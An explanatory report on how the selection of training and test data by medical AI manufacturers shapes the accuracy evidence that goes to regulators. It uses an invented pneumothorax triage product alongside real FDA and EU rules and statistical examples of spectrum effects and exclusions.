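# How manufacturers' choice of training and test data affects the evidence for approving medical AI

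## How a medical AI device is tested and approved

Medical AI devices are software products, sometimes built into a machine, that use a model trained on past patients' data to help clinicians detect, diagnose or predict disease. Many of them work on medical images. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, let at least 255 radiology AI products onto the market in 2025 through a single route, 510(k) clearance. Before selling such a product, a manufacturer must submit evidence that it works to the FDA in the US or, for most software of this kind in the European Union, to a private assessor called a notified body. In both places the manufacturer produces the evidence and usually chooses the cases it is based on.

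This section follows an invented company that wants to sell software for flagging collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space around the lung. It can kill quickly, but the X-ray that shows it may wait in a long queue. The software scores every new X-ray and flags the suspicious ones so that a radiologist can open them first. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists this type of device as "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". Such software may alert clinicians to an X-ray, but it is not allowed to point to a spot on the image or remove any X-ray from the queue.

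The company first writes down the software's purpose and the patients it is meant for, such as adults who have a frontal chest X-ray in an American hospital. Those patients and settings are the intended-use population, and the test is supposed to show how well the software will perform on them.

### From hospital archive to finished model

Next the company needs thousands of X-rays, and it probably owns none. Companies often do not own the data they need, and new expert readings are slow and expensive, according to *Artificial Intelligence in PET* (Sitek, Ahn and colleagues, 2021), a paper written largely from inside the imaging industry. So the invented company signs agreements with three hospitals, which send it 30,000 old X-rays and the reports that radiologists wrote at the time.

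During training, the model turns an X-ray into a score between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the label (collapsed lung or not) and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across the images. The engineers hold back some of the X-rays for tuning, which means deciding when to stop training, which version of the model to keep, and the score above which the software should raise a flag. The tuning X-rays also count as training data, because they too shape the product. Engineers often call them a "validation set", whereas regulators use "validation" for the final test.

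SmartChest, a real product of this type from the French company Milvue, went through much the same process. In the summary that the FDA published after clearing it in May 2024, Milvue reports training the model on 9,560 images from the unfiltered stream of examinations at four French institutions. Of these, 713 showed a collapsed lung. Milvue tuned the model on a separate set and measured it on a testing set, and could then change the data or the model's structure if the results were poor. This made the testing set part of development. For the figures it gave the FDA, Milvue used different cases, with 300 X-rays for each of the two conditions the software flags, all from American sites.

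Test data are the cases used to measure the finished model for the submission, the file of evidence that the manufacturer sends to the regulator. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), Chen, Lu and Simonetti, all at the FDA, advise manufacturers to freeze the model before anyone collects or unmasks the test data, and to keep the developers from seeing those data at all, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit them.

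If the company shuffled its 30,000 images and set 1,000 aside at random for testing, the test X-rays would come from the same machines and hospitals as the training X-rays. Chen and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on such similar data tends to be too high. The remedy is external validation, which means testing the model on data from places that supplied none of its training data. Qure.ai, an Indian company, did this for its collapsed-lung software, qXR-PTX-PE. According to the summary that the FDA published in August 2023, 74% of the training data came from India, 20% from the EU and only 3.9% from the US, while all the test X-rays came from American hospitals that had supplied no training data.

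Testing also requires a reference standard, which is the best available judgment of whether each X-ray shows a collapsed lung. For some diseases, the standard can be a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. For collapsed lungs, manufacturers have mostly relied on experts' readings of the images. Qure.ai used three thoracic radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience. Milvue had two radiologists read every case independently and brought in a third when they disagreed, with the majority deciding. Such a panel can be wrong, and its errors can make the software look more or less accurate than it is.

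### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose the invented company has a test set of 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a collapsed lung according to the reference standard and 800 do not. It runs the frozen software on the set once and counts the results.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises a flag | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Software raises no flag | 20 | 760 | 780 |
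| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 760 of 800, or 95%. Changing the score at which the software flags a case usually raises one and lowers the other. If the company lowers that score, the software might catch 190 of the collapsed lungs, raising sensitivity to 95%, but false alarms might rise from 40 to 100, lowering specificity to 87.5%.

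Because of this trade-off, manufacturers usually also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the cutoff score they choose. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. The test set contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. An AUC of 0.97 means that the diseased X-ray has the higher score in 155,200 of them, with ties counting as half. A model that scored at random would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. A high AUC does not guarantee that the company has chosen a sensible cutoff, which is one reason to report sensitivity and specificity as well.

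All these figures come from a limited number of cases, so they carry some luck. A 95% confidence interval expresses how much. If the company drew many test sets from the same source and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion p measured on n cases, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the sensitivity probably lies between about 86% and 94%. With only 50 collapsed lungs, the interval would run from 82% to 98%. Qure.ai's software flagged 190 of 201 collapsed lungs and did not flag 397 of 412 other X-rays, a sensitivity of 94.5% (interval 90.4% to 97.2%) and a specificity of 96.4%. Its AUC was 0.989, above the pass mark of 0.95 that the company had set.

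That definition covers only samples "from the same source", so the interval accounts only for chance differences between those samples. If the company's source contains few difficult X-rays, the interval will be just as narrow and look just as reassuring.

### Old records, new patients and working radiologists

The invented company tested its software on existing X-rays, so its study is retrospective. In a prospective study, researchers fix the plan first and then collect cases as patients arrive. Chen and colleagues prefer a prospective study in the intended-use population. Where this is not feasible, they suggest a compromise they call prospective-retrospective, in which the company draws cases from an archive using a rule it fixes before anyone unmasks the data.

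Companies can save time by testing on archived images. About 7.5% of the images in Milvue's French stream showed a collapsed lung, and at that rate a company would have to collect some 2,700 consecutive X-rays to find 200 collapsed lungs. Someone searching old radiology reports could find them much faster. The resulting test sets contain a much higher proportion of disease than a consecutive stream. Collapsed lungs made up a third of Qure.ai's test set and, according to a table in RAPS's handbook for regulatory professionals, *From X-Rays to AI*, 139 of the 619 cases for BriefCase, another triage tool. The RSNA, the main North American society of radiologists, wrote in 2026 that prospective trials of AI devices "remain relatively lacking".

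Another choice is whether to test the software alone or the clinicians who use it. A standalone test measures the software by itself, as in the table of counts. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the software, and researchers compare the results. The evidence required depends on the product. Under the eCFR, the maker of software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist must show that it improves the radiologist's performance. The maker of triage software must show "effective triage", such as faster review of urgent images. In practice, evaluators of triage devices rely mainly on standalone tests, according to RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. Qure.ai reported the average time a notification takes to reach the radiologist's worklist, which was 10 seconds. That figure doesn't show how much sooner a busy radiologist opens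 the X-ray, which is arguably what patients care about.

### Three routes to the American market

By this point the invented company has paid for the hospital agreements, the engineers and the radiologists on the reference panel, and has either run the test itself or hired a contractor to run it. It now also pays the regulator to review the file. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the standard fees for the year starting in October 2026 as $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval. Small businesses pay a quarter of these fees.

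The regulatory route depends on risk and precedent. The FDA sorts devices into classes I, II and III, from low risk to high, and triage software is in class II. The company will therefore almost certainly seek 510(k) clearance. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, it must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and the two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA usually decides within 90 days, based on what the company has submitted. It does not test the software on its own cases as part of this procedure.

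Qure.ai and Milvue both named Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage as their predicate. In the FDA summary, Qure.ai reports 94.5% sensitivity for collapsed lungs, compared with 88.9% for Lunit's product, but the two companies evidently measured their products on different X-rays. Lunit's confidence interval runs from 85.6% to 92.2%. By the formula for proportions, an interval that wide fits a test with about 340 collapsed lungs, and Qure.ai's test had 201. Chen and colleagues recommend testing a device and its comparator on the same patients, because otherwise one set may be harder than the other. The two percentages therefore can't show whether Qure.ai had better software or easier cases.

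510(k) review is still more than a formality. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software, from it (also reported by Al-Faruque, 2026, in *This Week at FDA*). According to Carey, the agency disclosed in its reply that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) that it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Reviewers evidently do challenge how companies test their devices, but the applicant still designs the study under review.

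If nobody had ever sold triage software for X-rays, there would be no predicate, and the company would file a De Novo request. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes this as the route for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA aims to decide in 150 review days. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type with rules that also apply to later products of that type, and their makers can use the first product as a predicate.

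Premarket approval is for class III devices, which sustain life or could do serious harm. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls it the most stringent type of application. The company must supply enough "valid scientific evidence" to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate, and the application normally includes a section on clinical investigations. According to FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, the agency considers the people for whom the device is intended, among other factors. Strictly, only this route ends in "approval", while a 510(k) ends in "clearance" and a De Novo request in a "grant". People outside the field tend to call all three "approval", and "authorisation" is the term that covers them all.

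### Assessment in Europe

The EU has no central agency equivalent to the FDA. To sell there, a manufacturer must put a CE marking on its product. According to a European Commission proposal, devices fall into four risk classes, which determine whether a notified body must be involved before the marking is applied. This is required for class IIa and above. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a guide to the official guidance on software, concludes that most medical software falls into class IIa or higher, so the invented company should expect to need a notified body.

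A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, reviews its technical file and assesses its clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's own case that the device performs as intended. As in the US, the assessor works mostly from a file that the manufacturer has put together. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's main law on medical devices, requires the body to be independent of the manufacturer, but the manufacturer may choose any notified body in the EU (EUPATI, *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*). In May 2026 the Commission issued uniform procedures and timelines for these bodies (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*). The EU's AI Act will add duties for medical AI from August 2028, a year later than first planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices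 and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

### A figure and its cases

The invented software's 90% sensitivity depends on both the software and the 200 X-rays used to test it. Suppose that 30 of those X-rays showed only a thin rim of air, which is easy to overlook, and that the software missed 15 of them. If the company's archive search had missed those 30 X-rays, the same software would have caught 165 of the remaining 170 and scored 97%, even if nobody meant to flatter the product. The company seeking authorisation generally chooses the test X-rays, which raises the question of how much a regulator or hospital can conclude from the reported accuracy.

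## What the rules fix and what they leave to the manufacturer

The US, the EU, Japan and China all have rules or official guidance on the data used to train and test medical AI, but few of these texts specify which cases a company must use. Most state principles, such as that test patients should resemble the patients the device is intended for. The manufacturer decides how each principle applies to its product and must defend that interpretation to a regulator or notified body, which can reject it. How strictly the principles bind the company depends on the type of device and the legal force of each text.

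### Binding rules in the United States

For class II devices, the binding rules on test data come mainly from special controls, which are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device and publishes as regulations. A new product that does not meet them falls outside the type and is automatically in class III, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026).

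The invented company's product must meet the special controls for triage software. According to the eCFR, its test set must contain "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts" for the company to estimate accuracy, with confidence intervals, for each group. The regulation gives only broad examples of these groups, including patients with associated diseases and images acquired in a particular way. The company must also describe the test protocol and data set it specified in advance, report how the software performs by itself, and summarise the results in the labelling.

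The rule doesn't give a number for "sufficient." Suppose that 40 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the company's test set came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients who are too ill to move. The software detects 30 of those and 150 of the other 160, which is still 180 of 200 overall. Its sensitivity is 75% on the portable X-rays (interval roughly 62% to 88%) and 94% on the rest. The company has estimated accuracy for the group, as the rule requires, but the rule doesn't specify whether 40 cases are enough, whether 75% is acceptable, or whether portable X-rays count as an "important" group. An FDA reviewer has to decide these questions for each product.

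The rules for some other device types are worded more strictly. For software that both detects and characterises findings such as fractures, the eCFR requires a test set "representative of the typical patient population". The company may enrich the set, which means adding extra cases of a particular kind, only to get enough cases from important groups. The special controls for triage software contain no such limit.

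The most recent of these rules, from June 2026, covers certain software that takes measurements from medical images. The FDA requires manufacturers of this software to test it on data independent of the training data and to describe the training data in detail, including how people labelled them. The special controls for triage software contain neither requirement. A reviewer would probably still reject a triage product that the company had tested on its own training images, but would have to rely on judgment because the text of those controls doesn't rule this out.

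The unevenness arises because the FDA writes rules for new types of device one type at a time, each starting from the first applicant's file. The June 2026 rule, for example, began with Caption Health's De Novo request for software that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA granted the request in February 2023 and added the rule to its regulations more than three years later.

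A broader FDA regulation requires the company to state in every 510(k) that it believes everything in the submission is truthful and accurate, and that it has omitted no material fact. This forbids invented results but does less to prevent selective testing, because a company can accurately describe a test set that it chose to favor its device. The regulation also does not specify whether an earlier, disappointing test on other X-rays counts as a material fact.

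### The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA has set out in much more detail what it would like to see, but only in a draft guidance with little legal force. The draft covers AI-enabled devices of all kinds, whichever route they take to market. The FDA's notice announcing it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes the draft as neither final nor for implementation. Even the final version will not bind the FDA or companies, which may take another approach if it satisfies the law. In the draft, "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement (FDA, 2025).

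The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance, which was still a draft in early December 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed it on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the draft moved to the top list for fiscal 2027, so the FDA has until the end of September 2027 to meet its goal.

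Companies would still be unwise to ignore the FDA's recommendations. The FDA based them on its experience of reviewing AI devices, so they probably resemble what reviewers already ask for. Reviewers can also request more information before they decide. A company that departs from a recommendation has to persuade them some other way, and it can't sell its product in the meantime.

**Separation.** The FDA wants the company to describe the controls that kept its test data out of model development. The company should also justify why its test counts as robust external validation, which generally requires test data from new sites. To follow the draft, the invented company would need test data from sites other than the three hospitals that supplied its archive.

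The FDA says that relying on a single site is generally not appropriate, and that "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate for testing a device. The number is an example, so a test at two sites could pass and a test at five could fail. The FDA also mentions mixing different settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. A company could match the three-site example with teaching hospitals in Boston, Houston and Seattle, all with new machines and specialist staff, and a reviewer could still ask why the test included no community hospitals. The company chooses the sites and the data collection period, but its submission should name every site and state the period.

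Developers may clean their training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records. For test data, the FDA recommends only the processing that the product itself will apply in use, and it wants developers to justify any exclusions on the same basis. For example, a company has a good reason to leave blurred X-rays out of the test if its software automatically rejects them, but a much weaker reason if the software would score them in a hospital.

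The submission should explain how the data represent the intended-use population in disease severity and subtype, other illnesses, age, sex, race, ethnicity and imaging equipment. Old archives often lack some of this information. If so, the manufacturer should explain the gap and justify using the data anyway, so an archive with no record of patients' race may still be usable.

A company that tests on foreign patients should explain how the patients, medical practice, and the frequency and course of the disease compare with those in the US. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US test data than traditional devices because they can be more sensitive to quirks in the data, but it gives no percentage. Qure.ai avoided both issues by testing only on American X-rays.

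The company should report results for subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, site, equipment and features of the disease. If it wants to claim a particular accuracy in one subgroup, it needs enough cases there to support the claim statistically. Otherwise the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers of patients". The agency is concerned that a good overall result can hide a poor result in one subgroup, as with the portable X-rays, and that poor subgroup results may narrow the population for which the company can sell the device.

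The study plan should include success criteria that the company set in advance and can justify clinically, and it should justify the sample size. The company should explain any changes it makes to the protocol midway and account for every patient it enrolled. All this makes it harder to change what counts as success after seeing the results, but the company still proposes the initial criteria, as Qure.ai did.

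### Enriched and reused test cases

The draft recommends representative data in general terms, but representative samples contain few sick patients. The FDA addresses this problem in two final guidance documents on computer-assisted detection, which is software that marks suspicious spots on an image. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies with clinicians, and *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* covers 510(k) submissions more generally. Both are non-binding and neither covers triage software, but Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, reports that it has seen the agency refer to the first for other kinds of device.

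In both documents the FDA accepts a test on consecutive cases, meaning all cases from a site that meet the entry criteria. It also permits enrichment with diseased cases, because this saves effort, but warns that the resulting figures may not generalise to the intended-use population. A company may also add cases that clinicians find difficult, such as small colon polyps, a practice the agency calls stress testing.

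The FDA writes that enriching a test set with cases chosen by how the device performs on them "would not be appropriate". The invented company would be doing this if it ran its software on 5,000 archived X-rays and filled the test set with those the software had got right.

A company can follow that rule and still end up with an easy test set. For example, it could choose cases by searching old radiology reports for the word "pneumothorax", without looking at the software's output. The search would find the collapsed lungs that a radiologist noticed and wrote down, but miss those that the radiologist overlooked. In the same guidance, the FDA suggests, but does not require, that a study report results both for an enriched set and for a set of consecutive cases from each site. Readers could then see how far the two differ.

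The FDA is firmer about using the same test cases repeatedly. A company that tests version after version on one set will gradually tune the software to it, even if no engineer ever sees an image, because people keep the versions that score well. The FDA therefore discourages reuse. For companies that want to do it anyway, the agency recommends several controls:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing
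- put a small fixed limit on how often any case can serve
- let nobody involved in development see more than summary results
- log every access to the data
- report accuracy separately for the cases that earlier tests used and for the fresh ones

The audit trail should also cover results that the company did not report to the agency. A reviewer could then see how many attempts preceded the successful one, which would help detect favourable selection. But this is a recommendation, and it applies only to companies that reuse test data. It does not cover a company that tries a fresh test set each time and submits the best result, though the duty to omit no material fact may still apply.

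The FDA also recommends comparing a new device with its predicate on the same data set if possible, and otherwise using a data set comparable to the one reported for the predicate. The second option creates something like a common standard by precedent, since each applicant has a reason to copy the design of an earlier successful test. Its weakness is that if the predicate was tested on easy cases, the new device will be too.

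Much of the detail in the rules is probably settled in private. The FDA recommends that companies send in their test protocols for comment before they start, through what it calls a Pre-Submission. In that exchange, the company and the agency work out how many cases are "sufficient" and which hospitals are "representative". The FDA's answers seem to vary. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with this process, wrote that in early 2024 it was still seeing "significant variability" in what the FDA expected of clinical studies for detection software, more than a decade after the agency first issued guidance on them. Innolitics has some interest in the process looking difficult, but it also sees more of these exchanges than most outsiders do.

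### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, the 2017 law that notified bodies apply, has no provisions on training data or on how many hospitals a test should cover. Under Article 61, the manufacturer specifies and justifies the level of clinical evidence, which must suit the device's characteristics and purpose. Annex XIV requires the clinical evaluation to be thorough and objective and to consider both favourable and unfavourable data. A company that ran four tests and showed the notified body only the three with favourable results would therefore have trouble defending its evaluation. Beyond these requirements, the notified body decides whether the evidence is adequate, and two notified bodies may well decide differently.

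The AI Act is more specific about data. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. ("Validation" is used here in the engineering sense, meaning data for tuning.) The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. A company that trained and tested its software only in Parisian teaching hospitals and then sold it to rural clinics across the EU would find this requirement hard to meet. Manufacturers must also examine their data for possible biases and identify gaps.

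Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics it used. The article sets no minimum, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Once these duties apply to medical AI, in August 2028 under the postponed timetable, the EU's rules will be stricter on paper than those in the US. The Act will require representative data for every medical AI device it classes as high-risk, whereas the FDA requires it for some device types and recommends it for the rest. The practical difference may be smaller, because "sufficiently representative" leaves about as much room for argument as "sufficient numbers of cases", and the manufacturer still picks the hospitals. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised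 standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

### International principles, Japan and China

Regulators agree more on general principles. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate, issued its own version in January 2025. Under these principles, study participants and data sets should represent the intended patients, training data should be independent of test data, and companies should establish the reference standard by the best available methods. Another principle, which the FDA cites in its draft, is to consider how the clinician and the AI perform together where a clinician remains involved. The principles are difficult to disagree with, partly because they contain no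 numbers and leave open what a company should do when two of them conflict. For example, a hospital with an excellent reference standard may have patients who are very different from the intended ones.

Guidance issued by China's device reviewers in 2022 is more specific than the American texts about the mix of cases in each data set. It advises companies to balance the training set across categories, let the test set follow the real distribution of cases, and make sure that no case appears in more than one set. The invented company's test set contains far more collapsed lungs than routine X-rays would. An American reviewer would probably regard that as ordinary enrichment, but under the Chinese wording the company would have to explain it. The guidance is not compulsory, and companies may use other methods that satisfy the law.

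Since 2021, Japan's health ministry has allowed companies to evaluate diagnostic devices on archived images without a formal clinical trial, provided that the study involves no additional intervention on patients. This lowers the cost of evidence considerably. It also makes the rule for selecting cases from the archive more important, because no trial is enrolling patients as they arrive.

### The case for deciding case by case

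Regulators have good reason not to set a required number of hospitals and patients, because medical AI devices do very different things and no single protocol could serve them all. The FDA lists how the tests differ. A device that measures something may need a study of whether it gives the same answer twice. A device that monitors patients over time and needs regular recalibration may need a study of its stability. Software that predicts the course of a disease may need records covering years of follow-up.

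Diseases differ just as much, both in how common they are and in how they can be confirmed. Finding 200 collapsed lungs would take about 2,700 consecutive X-rays, but finding 200 cases of a condition that affects one patient in 200 would take 40,000. A rule requiring consecutive cases would be a nuisance when testing a product for collapsed lungs and could make it impossible to test one for the rarer condition. The FDA acknowledges that studies in actual clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare. One rule couldn't set the reference standard for every disease either, because a biopsy is available for some and only a panel's reading for others.

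Rigid rules can also become outdated as equipment changes, and they can keep useful products from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay access to beneficial tools. The comments respond to the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI devices (2026), so they bear on test data only indirectly. The Chamber also represents the companies that would have to follow stricter rules.

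These arguments work well against one rule for all medical AI but are much weaker against a specific rule for one type of device and one disease. Qure.ai's and Milvue's products do the same job under the same special controls, and nothing about the disease explains why each company should design its own test set. The FDA already writes special controls for each type of device, and it could in principle require test sets to include a minimum number of small collapsed lungs, or data from community hospitals. Doing so would take expert work for each disease, and the agency would have to keep the numbers up to date, which is a real burden but a different objection from the claim that devices are too diverse.

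The manufacturer's flexibility also depends heavily on the reviewer. The petition that the FDA refused in April 2026 covered four types of radiology AI. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), it asked for a partial exemption from 510(k) review in exchange for added special controls. Those written controls would have had to replace much of the reviewers' scrutiny. Controls as general as the present ones could not do so, because a company could satisfy most of their wording with a well-documented but easy test set.

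### Who decides what

The US texts divide the main decisions for the invented company's triage software as follows. The recommendations come from the 2025 draft and, by analogy, from the guidance on detection software. An FDA reviewer can still object to anything in the last column.

| Decision | Binding rule | FDA recommendation | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | No number; cases must allow estimates for the intended patients and equipment | Sites that supplied no development data; three diverse US sites may be appropriate | Which hospitals, and how many cases from each |
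| Years | None | State the period; retire images from outdated equipment when reusing test data | Which years |
| Exclusions | Describe a test protocol specified in advance | Exclude only in line with what the product does in use; account for every patient | The criteria |
| Disease severity | Enough cases from "important" groups | Describe the spread of severity and explain how it represents real patients | The proportions of mild and severe cases |
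| Sample size | "Sufficient numbers" | Justify the size statistically | The number, and how wide an interval to accept |
| Reference standard | No method specified | Use the best available evidence; report the experts' qualifications and disagreements | Follow-up tests or a panel; the size of the panel; how to settle disagreements |
| Pass mark | Show "effective triage"; no figure in the regulation | Fix it in advance and justify it clinically | The measure and the threshold to propose |

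## How the choice of test cases changes measured accuracy

The mix of mild and severe cases a manufacturer chooses for a test can greatly change the measured accuracy. In the examples below, the invented company's collapsed-lung model stays the same and only the test changes.

### Easy and hard cases

The software scores each X-ray from 0 to 1, but the arithmetic is simpler on a stretched scale. Stretching the scale keeps the X-rays in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. On the stretched scale, suppose the scores of X-rays without a collapsed lung follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Large collapsed lungs are easy to find, and their scores follow N(2.5,1). Thin rims of air are hard to find, and their scores follow N(0.8,1), so they overlap heavily with the scores of X-rays without a collapsed lung.

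The AUC is the probability that a diseased X-ray outscores a healthy one. The difference between two such scores also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the gap d between the two groups' means, and its standard deviation is √2. Therefore

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from N(0,1) falls below x. This gives 0.96 for the easy cases and 0.71 for the hard ones. In a mixed test set, the AUC is the average of these two figures, weighted by the share of each kind of case.

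If the company sets the cutoff at 1.28, 90% of the healthy X-rays fall below it, so the specificity is 90%. The software then flags 89% of the easy cases and 32% of the hard ones.

| Share of diseased cases that are easy | AUC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.91 | 77% |
| 50% | 0.84 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 43% |
| 0% | 0.71 | 32% |

Increasing the share of easy cases from 50% to 80% raises the AUC from 0.84 to 0.91 and the sensitivity from 60% to 77%. With 200 diseased X-rays in each test, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are about 53% to 67% with the first mix and 72% to 83% with the second. The intervals don't overlap, so a reader who saw only the two results would probably conclude that they came from different products.

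Researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines it as variation in a test's performance among subgroups of the population. AI that looks for heart attacks in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, shows a gap much like the one in the invented example. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 94,510 participants. Some heart attacks visibly raise one segment of the trace, and for those the AI had an AUC of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 94%. For heart attacks without that sign, which often cause only subtle changes, the AUC was 0.71 and the sensitivity 65%. The pooled figures mix several products and hospitals, so the type of heart attack may not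 explain the whole gap.

Gaelzer and colleagues also found a sensitivity of 92% in retrospective studies and 66% in prospective ones. Only three of the ten studies were prospective. Those three may have enrolled more patients with subtle heart attacks, so the gap may be partly due to case mix rather than study design.

Measured specificity also depends on which X-rays without a collapsed lung are in the test set. Skin folds and the large air pockets of emphysema can look like a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Suppose such lookalikes have scores distributed as N(1,1) and make up a fifth of the X-rays without a collapsed lung. The software correctly leaves only 61% of them unflagged, and its specificity drops from 90% to 84%. A company that collected its X-rays without a collapsed lung by searching old reports for "normal chest" would leave out most of the lookalikes and measure a specificity close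 to 90%.

In a case-control design, researchers recruit diseased and healthy people separately, which can make both groups too easy to classify. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, says these studies typically compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". It reports that, across 184 accuracy studies, case-control designs overestimated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

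"Threefold" refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in diseased people divided by the odds in healthy people. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16. Tripling that to 48 means raising both to about 87%. The bias is therefore smaller than "threefold" suggests, but still enough to lift a mediocre product above a pass mark of 85%. The threefold figure is also an average over many kinds of medical test, most of them unrelated to AI, so it is a poor guide to how far off any single AI product's figures are.

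### Exclusions

A company can also change the case mix by leaving cases out, often for reasons that seem reasonable. For example, it might drop an X-ray because the experts on the reference panel can't agree whether it shows a thin rim of air, which leaves no clear verdict to score the software against. Experts disagree mostly about hard cases, so dropping the disputed ones tends to make the test set easier. In the half-and-half test set, dropping 50 of the 100 hard cases as ambiguous would raise the sensitivity from 60% to 70% and the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88.

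Rejecting images for poor quality can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues imagine two phone-camera products for skin disease that use the same diagnostic algorithm, but product A rejects more photographs than product B. Product A will probably look more accurate, because some of the rejected photographs were good pictures of difficult cases. Chen and colleagues suggest also reporting a worst case in which every rejected image counts as an error. Sensitivity is then the number of diseased patients the product detected divided by the number of all diseased patients, including those whose images it rejected.

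The trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, gives an idea of the size of this effect. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) could analyse 819 of the 892 participants who completed the procedures. Among those 819, the software detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87%. Another 40 people had no complete verdict from the reading centre that supplied the reference standard. Under the least favourable assumption about these 40, they calculated a sensitivity of 80.7%.

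The remaining 33 people had photographs that the software rejected as too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed gives 173 of 208 cases detected, or 83%. This is arguably too harsh, since a clinic would probably send a patient with unreadable photographs to an eye specialist. But the 73 missing patients were not a random sample. Nearly half had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those in the analysis.

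Writing a good exclusion rule in advance is hard. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) describes the boundary between usable and unusable tissue images as fuzzy, and recommends that developers define it before collecting test data and provide example images from both sides. Researchers also disagree about how many low-quality images belong in a data set. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by FDA scientists, rejects earlier advice to include only the highest-quality images, because clinicians will use the software on worse ones.

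Outsiders often can't tell which cases a study left out. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, a review of 27 studies, found that many described their exclusion criteria poorly and that several did not make clear whether they had enrolled patients consecutively or at random.

### Hospitals and scanners

Hospitals use different machines, exposure settings and image processing, any of which can change the software's scores. Suppose one hospital's machines raise every score by 0.5. The X-rays stay in the same order, so the AUC within that hospital is still 0.84 for the half-and-half mix. But at the fixed cutoff of 1.28, sensitivity rises from 60% to 73% and specificity falls from 90% to 78%. Radiologists there would get more than twice as many false alarms as the company advertised. If the company had left this hospital out of its test, nobody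 would know about the extra false alarms until the product was in use.

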